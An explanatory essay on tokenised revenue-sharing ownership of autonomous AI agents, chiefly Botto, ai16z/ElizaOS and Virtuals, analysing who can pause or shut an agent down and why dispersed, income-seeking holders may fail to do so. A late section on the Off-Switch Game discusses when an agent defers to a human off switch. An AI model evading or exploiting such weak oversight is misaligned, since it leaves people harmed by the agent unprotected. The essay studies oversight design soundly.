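# Revenue-sharing ownership of autonomous agents and owners' willingness to intervene

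## Income rights, control rights and the ways to stop an agent

Under revenue-sharing ownership of an autonomous agent, many investors hold claims on the money the agent earns. These claims are usually tokens, which are tradable units recorded on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common). An autonomous agent is software that acts, earns and spends over long periods without a person approving each step. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) similarly describes systems that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. If the agent does harm, somebody has to be able to stop it, and the people with that power may be the investors who share its earnings. Owners have rarely had to decide whether to stop a tokenised agent so far, so most of the evidence on how they behave comes from other blockchain systems, companies and experiments.

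Botto, which makes and sells digital art, is old for its field and unusually well documented. The German artist Mario Klingemann launched it in 2021. Each week it generates up to 70,000 images, and a "taste model", a program that learns from earlier votes, picks 350 of them. Members vote on these, and the winner goes to auction. Total sales had passed $6 million by March 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). According to KQ2, the community has more than 28,000 members, of whom about 5,000 are active.

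Botto only partly fits the definition of an autonomous agent because people still choose most of what it sells, though this is changing. In the last week of each recent thirteen-week season, voting stops and the taste model chooses the work. In May 2026, MannyBotto's *BIP-96* proposed a season-long trial in which Botto would make its own pick every week alongside the members' choice. Holders passed it with 3.25 million tokens in favour and none against.

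Suppose that one evening Botto starts producing images that defame a real person, and one is about to go on sale. Who could stop it that night?

### Tokens, smart contracts and DAOs

A token can give its holder a claim on income, a vote, both or neither, depending on the smart contracts behind it. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that carry out their rules automatically. For example, one might send one per cent of any money it receives to a particular address. A smart contract keeps running as long as the blockchain does, and nobody can halt or change it unless its developers built in a way to do so.

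A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), run by token votes and smart contracts, governs Botto. ("Autonomous" here refers to the organisation's rules, not to AI.) Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies, since members vote on proposals in proportion to what they own. Weiss also reports the standard complaint that DAOs are "decentralization theater", because anyone may vote but a few large holders often decide the result. Simon Hudson, who leads Botto's DAO, told Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO* that it is structurally a plutocracy, and that typically only one to two hundred people vote on the art in a given week.

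### How a dollar reaches a holder

Under *direct distribution*, everyone who holds the token gets a share. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7641*, propose a common standard for doing this on Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts most such projects. Revenue flows into a pool that the token's contract holds. From time to time someone calls a "snapshot" function, which records every holder's balance at that moment. A holder can then call "claim", once per snapshot, and in the authors' worked example receives

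p × R × (a / A)

where R is the revenue since the previous snapshot, p the fraction that the designer has set aside for payouts, a the holder's tokens and A all the tokens in existence. The rest of the revenue stays in the pool. A holder can get at it only by calling "burn", which destroys the holder's tokens in exchange for a proportional slice of the pool. This puts a floor under the token's price, since nobody need sell for less than the slice is worth. The authors had AI developers in mind, who would sell tokens in an "initial model offering" and route users' fees to the buyers. The standard is still a draft. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, list it as one in their catalogue of 70 Ethereum proposals, though they add that developers already use many drafts in live systems. HIVE, a project whose AI agents launch tokens, has a cruder scheme: 20% of the revenue goes straight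 to the 250 largest holders.

*Payment to stakers* goes only to holders who lock up their tokens, which is what "staking" means. Botto's *Rewards* requires 2,000 staked tokens and divides the money according to how many voting points each participant spent that week, so holders must also vote to be paid. The voters' share used to be half of all revenue. In October 2025, *BIP-83 (F)* (hudsonsims.eth, 2025) proposed 40% for voters, 10% for people who earn reputation points through other contributions, and 50% for the treasury, provided that holders also suspended a contribution to the token's trading reserves. *BIP-83 (C)*, also by hudsonsims.eth, put the suspension to a vote, and both measures passed almost unopposed. The same proposal valued 2.9 million tokens at $750,000, so the required 2,000 tokens cost roughly $500 at the time.

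In a *buyback*, the agent spends its revenue on its own tokens in the open market, which tends to raise their price, but holders receive no money. Superior Agents' *Tokenized Agents & Revenue Pools* describes a version in which users' fees buy the agent's token from a trading pool. The contract destroys 10% of the purchased tokens and sends the other 90% to the agent's original owner, so early investors gain only if the price goes up.

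These schemes can differ widely, as a small example shows. An agent has 1,000,000 tokens trading at $1 each, and one holder owns 10,000 of them, or 1%. The agent earns $1,000 and sets half aside for holders.

- Direct distribution pays the holder 1% of $500, which is $5, or half a cent from each dollar earned.
- If only 200,000 tokens are staked, the holder's 10,000 make up 5% of them and bring in $25, or two and a half cents per dollar (assuming that voting follows stakes). A holder who does not stake gets nothing.
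- In a buyback, $500 buys 500 tokens and the contract destroys them. If the market still values the whole agent at $1,000,000, each of the remaining 999,500 tokens is worth about $1.0005, and the holder is $5 richer on paper.
- Under Superior Agents' split, the contract destroys only 50 of the 500 tokens, and by the same reckoning the holder gains 50 cents. The agent's owner receives 450 tokens. The purchases also push the price up for a while, until the owner decides to sell.

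### Who has income and who has control

An income right is a claim on part of what the agent earns. A control right is the power to change, pause or end the agent. An ordinary company share includes both rights, but a token often does not, so treating them as one thing called "ownership" can be misleading.

A Botto holder who stakes 2,000 tokens or more and votes has both income and control rights. One who stakes fewer can vote but has no claim on the voters' share of revenue, since Botto's *Snapshot Votes* lets any staked token count in governance. A holder who leaves tokens in a wallet has neither right, although the token's price still gives that person a reason to care how much Botto earns. ERC-7641 on its own provides income without control. Its functions record balances, calculate and pay shares, and burn tokens. It has no functions for voting or pausing, though a developer could add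 them. The standard recommends a community vote only on which currencies the pool should accept.

Designers worry more about control without income. *Votes as buy orders*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, addresses attackers who acquire governance rights without the economic interest that normally comes with them. According to the proposal, voters bear the loss from a bad decision collectively but not individually, because the token loses as much value for those who opposed the decision as for those who backed it. To fix this, anyone voting with N tokens would have to stand ready, for a week after a successful vote, to buy N more at 80% of the price when voting began.

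### Five places to stop an agent

| Stopping point | Who sits there | How fast they can act |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company whose AI model the agent uses | Minutes for a model on the provider's own servers; not at all for a downloaded copy |
| Computer host | A cloud company, or the team that rents its machines | Minutes |
| Keys and passwords | Anyone who can log in to the agent's accounts or sign for its wallet | Minutes |
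| Contract administrator | Usually a committee, of which a fixed number must sign | As long as it takes to collect signatures; seconds if software can trigger the stop |
| Holders' vote | Token holders | Days to weeks |

A refusal by one model provider would probably interrupt an agent like Botto rather than end it. Botto uses image models such as Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky, whose developers have released versions for anyone to download, and no provider can withdraw a copy from somebody else's machine. Hudson told Meier that Botto's design is modular so that the team can swap language models in and out.

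The host matters because most "blockchain AI" does not run on a blockchain. Xia and colleagues cite research finding that AI token projects do most of their computing elsewhere, with the blockchain handling coordination and payment. Botto's treasury pays for ordinary servers, and somebody can turn those off. (Some developers build agents specifically so that no owner has such a switch.)

Keys let an agent spend. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes wallets in which the agent creates and keeps its own private key, while the contract separately records the human owner's address. The agent and owner therefore have distinct roles from the start. The design is a developer preview and has not had a security audit.

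Contract administrators have the most carefully specified powers, and the best examples come from blockchain finance. Lido stakes customers' ether for them, and its *Emergency Brakes* allowed any three of six committee members to halt withdrawals once, for 11 days, under a mandate that ran to 1 March 2026. Bancor's *Multisig Rights* lets five of seven key holders freeze an entire trading system, including deposits and withdrawals. At the exchange Balancer, holders partly automated the power to intervene. Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* records a vote that let the emergency group install software, managed by the monitoring firm Hypernative, to pause certain trading pools during an attack.

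The remaining option is for the holders themselves to vote to stop the agent. Botto's *Governance Process* gives moderators 48 hours to review a proposal (72 around a weekend), then allows seven days for debate and 72 hours for the vote. This takes at least 12 days, and moderators may schedule the vote up to a week after the debate closes. There is no faster procedure for emergencies. At least one weekly auction, and probably two, would go ahead in the meantime. A proposal needs 500,000 tokens' worth of votes to count and a two-thirds majority to pass, so anyone with slightly more than a third of the tokens cast can block it. Even a successful vote may only instruct others to act. At Balancer, for example, holders vote off the blockchain, and a group that holds the keys then carries out the result, formally without any say in it.

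The few people who run Botto are probably the only ones who could stop it immediately. Hudson coordinates the infrastructure, and Klingemann looks after the art engine and joked to reporters about being there to "make sure that it doesn't offend anybody". The token holders would need more than a week to stop it. The team has a financial interest in keeping Botto running, since half of the revenue goes to the treasury that funds the work, but its members can stop it without first persuading a few hundred investors.

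### What stopping can mean

An intervention is any act by which owners or their delegates limit, pause, shut down or undo what an agent does.

A *limit* takes away some of the agent's powers and leaves the rest. For example, emergency key holders at Olympus, which issues a currency token, can switch off the minting of new tokens or a single lending program. A *pause* is a reversible stop. Lido's pause expired automatically after 11 days, so the system would restart even if nobody acted, whereas Bancor's lasts until somebody lifts it. A *shutdown* is meant to be final, but that is hard to achieve when anyone with a copy of the software can start the agent again.

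*Return of income* means paying back what the agent earned by doing harm. Whether a vote can achieve this depends partly on the payout scheme. A vote can return money still in the treasury, but money that holders have already claimed is in their own wallets, and money spent on a buyback has gone to whoever sold the tokens.

Some interventions cost owners income by design. When Balancer's emergency group puts a trading pool into "recovery mode", customers can withdraw their share of the assets and the system stops charging its fees.

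### Ability, knowledge and willingness

An agent may go on doing harm because its owners want the income, because they have no working way to stop it, or because they don't know that they should. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the first bears on whether payouts make owners slower to intervene. If Botto's holders took 12 days to stop a harmful sale, the delay would not be evidence of greed, because the rules don't let them act any faster.

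A separate problem is that even diligent owners may not know what their agent is doing. *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026) calls influence over Botto "distributed but asymmetrical": members vote, but the taste model selects the images they see, and its exact scoring method is not public. Of the 70,000 images generated each week, only 350, or 0.5 per cent, reach the ballot. Not seeing the rest is fairly harmless in an art project, since most of those images never leave the system. Investors in a tokenised trading agent are worse off, because the actions they miss are trades made with somebody's money.

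Willingness is the hardest of the three to observe. It shows only when people who can stop the agent and know what is going on decide whether to act. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Klingemann described the temptation in its mildest form, asking whether members vote by taste "or do you vote because you think this will sell?" Hudson told Meier that chasing the token price would bring quick gains and eventually kill the project, and wondered whether participants could sometimes act against their short-term interest. Holding back can also make commercial sense, which is part of the case for a minimum auction price that Botto's members have been debating. The minimum would keep works off a weak market.

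Voting records will not always distinguish between the three explanations either. Gnosis' *Governance (GIPs)* reports that a third of the proposals put to a vote in that DAO fail because too few people take part, not because holders oppose them. If a motion to pause an agent failed this way, the missing voters might have been protecting their payouts, or they might not have known about the vote.

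## How a part-owner weighs a pause

Suppose an agent's holders have a working pause button and know that the agent may be doing harm. Whether they press it depends on what each of them stands to gain or lose. A small, simplified model helps separate these considerations. It is not an established result, although most of its parts come from a century of work on companies and their shareholders.

### The model

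A pause costs the owners R in lost income and prevents a harm of H with probability q. Each holder owns a share s of the income. The own-loss share, λ, is the fraction of the harm (from 0 to 1) that falls on the owners, as when a trading agent loses its investors' money. The rest falls on outsiders. The holder's concern for outsiders, w, is the number of dollars the holder would give up to spare them one dollar of harm.

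The holder's gain from a pause is then

q[sλH + w(1 − λ)H] − sR

The brackets contain the holder's share of the loss the owners avoid, plus the value the holder puts on sparing everyone else. The last term is the holder's share of the lost income.

A holder who wants a pause has to act, which can mean reading a proposal, signing a transaction and perhaps paying a fee. Acting makes a difference only if the holder is pivotal, meaning that their vote or act decides the outcome. So the holder acts if the gain from a pause, multiplied by the chance of being pivotal, outweighs the effort and expense. Holders who would lose from a pause make the same calculation before voting against it.

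Let H be $10 million, R $0.5 million and q 0.5. The pause prevents $5 million of expected harm for a tenth of that in lost income, so for society as a whole it is an easy decision. For someone who owns 1%, it depends on who suffers:

- If all the harm falls on the owners (λ = 1), the holder avoids an expected loss of $50,000 and gives up $5,000 of income, for a gain of $45,000.
- If it all falls on outsiders (λ = 0) and the holder cares nothing for them (w = 0), the pause just costs the holder $5,000.
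- If it all falls on outsiders and w is 0.001, the holder values their safety at a tenth of a cent per dollar. That comes to $5,000, and the holder breaks even.

In the last case, the size of a holder's stake determines which side they are on. In the table, every holder has λ = 0, w = 0.001, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being pivotal.

| Holder's share | Income lost in a pause | Gain from a pause | Expected value of voting |
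|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | −$45,000 | $45 (against) |
| 1% | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $4,500 | $4.50 (for) |
| 0.01% | $50 | $4,950 | $4.95 (for) |

If acting costs $10, the two smallest holders abstain even though they want the pause, while the 10% holder votes against it. In practice, a holder that large would be pivotal far more often than 1 time in 1,000, which gives it even more reason to vote. A pause that nearly every holder wants could therefore fail because only its largest opponent voted.

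When ownership is so dispersed that no holder has much influence alone, each has less income to protect but also less reason to get involved. A 0.01% holder, for example, has only $50 at stake. The net effect on holders' willingness to support a pause depends on how much they care, how often they think their vote matters and how much trouble it is to vote, all of which have to be measured.

The effect of splitting ownership is clearer when the harm falls on the owners (λ = 1). Every owner then wants the pause, so splitting the ownership further can only make them less willing to work for it. A 1% holder gains $45,000 from a pause, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing it about is worth $45, enough to justify $10 of effort. For a 0.01% holder, who gains $450, the same chance is worth 45 cents.

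Entirely selfish holders also agree, whatever the size of their stakes. When w is 0, s multiplies every remaining term in the formula, so a pause is worth it financially for all of them or none of them. In the example, it is worth it once the owners bear more than 10% of the harm.

### Owners without control

The chance of being pivotal was already a concern about companies in the 1930s. The classic statement is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Its statistics draw on Means's 1931 article, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which begins with a distinction much like the one between income rights and control rights. A child may own a business and have almost no power over it, while the child's guardian has great power over it and little stake in the profits. Means thought large companies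 were coming to resemble this arrangement.

Means sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who could choose the board of directors. Existing managers could do so in 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Shares in these companies were so scattered that no known owner had more than 5% of the votes. A shareholder could stay away from the meeting, attend and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign the vote over to a committee the managers had picked. The classification was rough because Means had reliable information on only about two-thirds of the companies, and some of his classifications of the rest were "careful guesses".

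Shareholders did sometimes revolt. In 1929 a group of them threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who had made themselves unpopular, supposedly by trying to turn their customers into vegetarians. Means compared the ordinary shareholder's part in such fights to that of a populace supporting a palace revolution.

In most countries outside the United States, a family or other large shareholder usually controls a company, according to later research reviewed in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025). The main danger there is "tunnelling", in which whoever controls the company diverts its money at the expense of the smaller owners. Token projects may be closer to this pattern than to the dispersed ownership of Means's railroads, because a few large holders often decide the votes. In the model, such a holder is nearly always pivotal, so effort is no obstacle,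 but they also have the most income to lose from a pause.

Tying votes to income, a standard remedy for tunnelling, could make this worse. Ma and Shleifer explain that theorists came to favour one vote per share because a vote on its own is worth so little to a small shareholder that somebody seeking control could buy up votes cheaply without paying for the income attached to them. The proposal to make token voters stand ready to buy more tokens responds to the same worry. Both remedies protect investors from people who have power but no stake. When the people harmed are outsiders, however, both give the most votes to those who earn the most from carrying on.

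### Free riding

The small holders in the table abstain because each would bear the full burden of acting and receive only a small part of the benefit. Economists call this free riding, and *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) is the standard account. Olson asked why shareholders tolerate managers who run a company for their own benefit, even though shareholders can legally dismiss them. He answered that a typical shareholder's effort will probably fail, and that if it succeeds, nearly all the gains go to the other shareholders. This holds even if all the shareholders agree on what should be done.

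Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to make acting alone worthwhile. In a "latent" group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference, so members don't act without "selective incentives", which reward only those who help or penalize only those who don't. Botto uses one by paying only the stakers who vote on the art. Similar payments for voting on a pause would get more small holders to vote. They would also bring out opponents, but the main opponent in the table already votes.

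Another remedy is to hand the decision to a few people. Olson cites a study of committees at a large bank, where those that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. Lido's pause committee had six members and Bancor has eight key holders, so blockchain developers seem to have reached much the same conclusion. A committee member is often pivotal, but may or may not have a large s or draw a salary from the agent's income.

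Someone could also try to buy out the small holders and then pause the agent. Grossman and Hart (1980) showed why this is difficult in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*. Suppose the agent's tokens are worth $20 million in total while it keeps running and $24.5 million if it stops, because the owners bear all the harm it causes. A bidder offers $22 million for all the tokens. A small holder who expects the bid to succeed does better by refusing, since the tokens will soon be worth more than the offer. If every holder reasons this way, the bid fails. The bidder would have to offer the full $24.5 million, leaving nothing to cover the cost of the bid. Grossman and Hart looked at rules in a company's charter that keep holdouts from receiving the whole gain.

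An investor who buys a smaller stake and campaigns for a pause faces a similar difficulty. As *Activism and Takeovers* puts it, the other shareholders enjoy part of the benefits without sharing the costs. All of this assumes that a pause makes the tokens more valuable. If the harm falls on strangers, a pause makes the tokens less valuable, and a purely financial buyer would have no reason to bid for the right to order one.

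### Limited liability

The share of a harm that owners bear depends partly on the law. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put into a company, however much it owes. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, stressed that this does not eliminate the risk but "merely shifts it" to the company's creditors. Their example is an entrepreneur who has invested $10,000 in a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. The entrepreneur has a strong incentive to choose investments with a high payoff but a low chance of success, because the owner takes most of the gains if they succeed and the lenders take most of the losses if they fail.

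Limited liability caps λ for an agent's holders. If the agent and everything it owns are worth $2 million, the owners can lose at most $2 million of a $10 million harm, so λ is at most 0.2. At that cap, a selfish 1% holder still gains $5,000 from the pause. If the agent and its assets are worth $800,000, the cap is 0.08 and the same holder loses $1,000. The holder breaks even at $1 million. Selfish owners will therefore prefer to let an agent run when it is worth little compared with the damage it can do.

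Regular payouts move money out of the treasury, which reduces the most an owner with limited liability can lose. An agent that distributes everything it earns may be worth very little when something goes wrong. But US courts have begun to question whether members of DAOs have limited liability at all.

Jensen and Meckling thought the market would deal with much of this problem for debt. Lenders who foresee the gamble pay less for the firm's bonds or write restrictions into the contract, so the owner bears the cost and has a reason to avoid it. This doesn't apply to someone whom an agent defames or defrauds, because that person never signed a contract with the owners and had no chance to charge them for the risk.

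Unlimited liability would give each shareholder a reason to track the company's debts and the other shareholders' wealth, which would be expensive for everyone. Limited liability saves that expense, which helps make a small stake attractive, but it also removes a reason for shareholders to monitor what they own.

### Does concern for outsiders shrink with the stake?

The most questionable assumption in the table is that every owner has the same w. This means someone who owns 0.01% of an agent cares as much about its victims as someone who owns 10%, which is why small holders favour the pause.

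Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have modelled shareholders' concern for society both with and without scaling it by the size of their stake. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) assumes that shareholders feel responsible only for their proportional share of the damage. Hart and Zingales chose this assumption to keep concern for society from overwhelming a small shareholder's profit motive. In the model, it means replacing w with s × k, where s is the owner's share and k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the owner cares. The share then multiplies every term, so large and small holders with the same k want the same thing. With λ at 0, they favour the pause if k is above 0.1. Dispersed ownership no longer makes owners less greedy, but it still reduces their effort. For example, a 0.01% holder with a k of 0.2 gains $50 from the pause, so an action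 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing it about is worth five cents to them.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, assume instead that investors put some weight on the welfare of everybody affected, and that this weight does not depend on how many shares they own. Investors who spread their money over many companies lose very little when one company cleans up, so even a slight concern for others is enough to decide how they vote. They conclude that a binding vote gives the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible.

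Their investors also care about the other shareholders' lost profits, which the model leaves out. Counting those profits at the same tenth of a cent per dollar lowers the 0.01% holder's gain only slightly, from $4,950 to about $4,450.

The optimistic conclusion about dispersed owners therefore depends on a psychological assumption that the same two economists had earlier rejected. Experiments on moral voting in large groups test that assumption more directly than theory can.

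Some economists doubt that investors will give up money for such reasons. Ma and Shleifer argue that if shareholders cared about the environment, for example, they would pay more for shares in companies that protected it, raising those companies' market value. They add that it has been hard to find goals for which shareholders would deliberately accept a lower value. In Hart and Zingales's model, however, shareholders feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so they will pay full price for shares in a polluting company and still vote to clean it up. If that is right, shareholders' concern for others would affect how they vote but not what they pay for shares.

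Shareholder votes offer some evidence that owners will give up profit to spare others harm. Broccardo and colleagues report that 20% of environmental and social proposals at American companies won majority support in 2021, up from 3% in 2016. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because a shareholder may back such a proposal expecting it to pay off in the long run. A vote on whether to pause a profitable agent that harms strangers would be a cleaner test.

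Dollar amounts can also mislead, because they don't show how much of an owner's wealth is at stake. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive whose only wealth is 5% of a $1 billion company. A worthless $100 million investment would cost this person a tenth of everything they own, so a small percentage stake can be a powerful incentive. Similarly, someone who has put their savings into 0.01% of an agent may be hurt more by giving up even a modest payout than the table suggests.

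### When holders don't know the odds

In the example, every holder knows that q, the chance that the pause prevents the harm, is 0.5. Real holders would have to guess, and the guess matters most to those with large stakes. With λ at 0 and w at 0.001, the 0.01% holder favours the pause if q is above 0.5%. The 1% holder needs q to be above 50%, and would lose $1,000 from the pause if it were 40%. An argument about whether the agent is doing any damage could therefore change a large holder's mind without changing a small holder's.

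Finding out whether a pause is needed also takes effort. Olson observed that people in large meetings don't study the issues as carefully as they would if the decision were theirs alone, for the same reason they don't contribute in other ways. Ten dollars might justify clicking on a ballot, but it wouldn't justify spending an afternoon going through a trading agent's transactions.

Some holders may prefer not to know about an incident. Hart and Zingales mention a field experiment in which 10 to 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might visit. A holder who likes the payouts may similarly avoid reading the incident report. An outside observer would see only that the holder never opened the report, and so could not easily tell owners who did not know from owners who did not want to stop the agent.

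### Selling instead of pausing

The model also has no market in which to sell the token. In practice, selling is usually the easiest thing for an unhappy holder to do, and according to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, Berle and Means regarded it as the only real power stockholders had. Economists, following Albert Hirschman, call selling "exit" and voting or putting pressure on management "voice".

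The option to sell can weaken support for a pause even when the owners would suffer the harm themselves. The 1% holder who gains $45,000 from a pause when λ is 1 could instead avoid the whole expected loss of $50,000 by discovering the problem first and selling at the old price, without persuading any other holder. The buyer would then take the loss. Once the news is out, the price has already fallen and selling no longer avoids the loss. The people who learn of the danger first are therefore the most tempted to sell quietly, though they are also best placed to raise the alarm.

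Selling does little to help outsiders who bear the harm. Broccardo and colleagues compared the two strategies and found that selling works only by lowering the company's market value, which leads some managers to clean up to restore it. Investors who don't care about pollution then buy the cheaper shares, which undoes part of the effect. Broccardo and colleagues cite press reports of hedge funds buying oil shares that more scrupulous investors had sold. They also cite a research review that found divestment had little or no effect on the prices of publicly traded shares, except in the very short term.

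If most investors are completely selfish, a vote achieves nothing. Broccardo and colleagues find that exit by the minority is then more effective than voice, though it generally still falls short. Voice also needs somebody to put the question to a vote. That is expensive in a public company, and small investors won't pay for it, so they suggest that "green" mutual funds could do it to attract customers. An agent's holders may have nobody to call a vote for them.

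A pause also loses a vote when a holder who would have supported it sells to someone who cares only about the income. Hart and Zingales describe a related process in company takeovers, which they call "amoral drift". In their example, a company can make $100 in profit cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A shareholder who puts a weight of more than 5/6 on social damage would vote for the clean option. If most shareholders are like this and the company is clean, its shares are worth $100 in total.

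A bidder who cares only about money now offers between $100 and $150 and announces that, if the bid succeeds, anyone who held out will have to sell at a lower price. Each shareholder reasons that their own decision to sell will almost certainly not determine the result, so they feel hardly any responsibility for the pollution. Selling also pays better whether or not the bid succeeds. They all sell, including those who would have voted against the bid, and the company becomes dirty.

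The reverse doesn't happen, because a public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and would own one worth $100 after cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales conclude that public companies tend to drift towards indifference. They add that American law now makes this kind of two-price offer difficult, and that common takeover defences force bidders to hold a vote, so the drift may be weaker than it once was.

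A token has no such defences unless its developers wrote them in. Anyone can quietly buy tokens on the open market, and each seller has the same excuse as Hart and Zingales's shareholders. A holder can instead burn tokens for a share of the revenue pool, as ERC-7641 allows. This gives no votes to a less scrupulous buyer, but it takes out money that might have compensated the victims.

### An agent that obeys its owners

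A better-designed agent might avoid these problems by stopping when it should. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot tries to maximise one human's utility without knowing exactly what that human wants. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

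Suppose the robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 5 on average, so waiting is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it considers both a good and a bad result possible. The incentive to wait weakens if the human makes mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

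The robot defers because doing so serves the human who controls the off switch, and the proof does not require that person's interests to match anyone else's. In an example where a selfish 1% holder controls the switch and all the harm falls on outsiders, letting the agent run is worth $5,000 to the holder but costs society a net $4.5 million. The agent proposes its plan and waits, the holder allows it, and the harm occurs even though the off switch works.

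In the game, a human's decision to leave the switch alone is evidence that the action is good. In a large group, however, holders may abstain because voting isn't worth $10 to them. A failed motion to pause is then very weak evidence, and an agent designed on this principle would be wrong to treat it as approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left games with more than one human to later work.

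## ElizaOS and Virtuals: investors in tokenised trading agents

In October 2024 Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, launched an investment fund that an AI version of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was supposed to run. Walters named it ai16z after Andreessen's firm, a16z, which was not involved. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) reports that the fund raised $75,000. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) puts the market value of its token eleven weeks later at $2.7 billion. By August 2026 Walters had declared the token dead and was starting again with the software.

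Yu and colleagues treat ElizaOS (called ai16z until January 2025) and Virtuals as the two dominant platforms for trading agents whose wallets anyone can inspect. Creators on Virtuals launch each agent with its own token, and they had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. Investors on both platforms resemble the holders in the model, but few seem to have had a pause button.

### What ai16z's holders bought

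ai16z began on DAOs.fun, a site where approved crypto traders raised money from their followers. Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun* describes the terms. A creator had a week to reach a target, and every contributor paid the same price. The creator then controlled the money through a smart wallet and traded with it, while contributors received tokens they could sell to anyone. A fund lasted between about three months and a year, though the creator could close it early. When it closed, holders could burn their tokens for a share of whatever it held. So holders had an income right that paid out at the end, and the creator had the control rights, including the power to shut the fund down.

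The project's own documents promised much more. ai16z (2024) said in its launch statement that the AI would eventually run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't tamper with. ElizaOS's *Eliza FAQ* called the token a "governance token" that let holders take part in decisions and propose initiatives. It also said holders would receive the tokens in the fund on 24 October 2025, a year after the launch.

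In the meantime, according to ai16z's notes on the first week, holders above a certain threshold would be able to pitch ideas to the agent, "AI Marc", in a chat channel. The agent would track how much money it would have made from each person's tips, and would give more weight to tips from people with good records and large holdings. A later ai16z overview offered "partner" status and a private chat channel to anyone with 100,000 tokens, which cost about $247,000 at the peak price of $2.47 given in ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*.

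Large holders could advise the agent but had no right to control it. If it had started promoting a scam, a large holder could have argued with it, and everyone else could have sold. DAOs.fun had not yet built a voting interface, so holders couldn't even vote to give up the ability to create more tokens, which had alarmed some buyers. The agent ran on test servers, and according to the FAQ, humans would influence its trades "for now".

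Some supporters thought an AI fund manager needed less watching than a human one. One argued in the first-week notes that the AI had no reason to run off with the money, because it didn't need to buy a Lamborghini.

### A new token on new terms

In autumn 2025 the project replaced its token, which had lost about 96% of its peak value. Under the terms in an October log of its Discord chat (ElizaOS, 2025), holders would get six new tokens for each old one, and another four would go to a "Generative Treasury" to seed autonomous agents. Holders of the 1.1 billion old tokens would end up with 6.6 billion out of an eventual 11 billion, so someone who had owned 1% of the old supply would own 0.6% of the new one. On its official token page, ElizaOS (2025) described this as a 40% expansion, but the increase from 6.6 billion to 11 billion is two-thirds, and 40% is the extra tokens' share of the new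 total.

Holders don't seem to have had a vote on any of this. Own Your Mind, an anonymous site that scores crypto projects, says that the team decided on the swap without a formal vote and that holders had no binding vote on anything else. This is thin evidence, but the project's own records support its account. In a Discord log from mid-November, ElizaOS (2025) listed a voting mechanism among the features that users were still asking for. The official token page covers supply and release dates but doesn't mention votes, income or redemption. Bankless complained that the token's role was still undefined, although Walters hoped to spend future revenue on buybacks.

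The original income right may have disappeared in the swap. The team scheduled the swap to begin on 21 October 2025, three days before the fund was due to distribute its holdings. The new token's page doesn't mention that distribution, and it is unclear whether it happened.

### How Virtuals divides up an agent

A creator on Virtuals pays 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's currency, to launch an agent. Investors then buy in with VIRTUAL. According to Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?*, once the agent reaches 42,000 VIRTUAL, the platform creates a billion agent tokens and pairs them with VIRTUAL in a trading pool that it locks for ten years.

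QuickNode describes these tokens as a share in an agent's activity, with governance rights and potential revenue. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2025* gives the example of an agent that plays a character in a Roblox game or streams on TikTok and shares its earnings with holders. Much of that sharing happens through buybacks. Forkast reports that the programme for buying and destroying agent tokens has received about 13 million VIRTUAL since October 2024.

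Virtuals has at least built a way for holders to vote. The launch code reviewed in Code4rena's security audit, *Virtuals Protocol* (2025), creates a DAO, a wallet, a tradable token and a separate voting token for each agent. But people get the voting token by staking their share of the agent's trading pool, so buying the tradable token alone doesn't appear to give them a vote.

DefiLlama's *$VIRTUAL Token Rights* explains that people who lock up VIRTUAL can also vote on platform-wide upgrades and spending, and that anyone with more than 0.10% of the resulting votes can submit a proposal. An investor worried about one misbehaving agent would have to buy and lock VIRTUAL, a different token from the agent's own, to take part.

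The winners of a vote still need someone to carry it out. Another Own Your Mind review states that Virtuals stores the agents' memories and personalities on its own infrastructure, and that the team can change the contracts. If that is right, the company could probably stop most agents on the platform without asking anyone. Each agent's developer also chooses the plugins that let it trade, and can presumably remove them.

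| | What the project promised | What holders could do |
|---|---|---|
| ElizaOS: income | A share of the fund's holdings in October 2025; later, possible buybacks | Sell the token; the new token's page mentions no income or redemption |
| ElizaOS: votes | A say in decisions through a "governance token" | Advise the agent if they held enough tokens; no binding vote |
| ElizaOS: keys, code and hosting | An AI sealed off from tampering | Nothing: the creator controlled the fund's wallet, and Walters owns the rights to the software |
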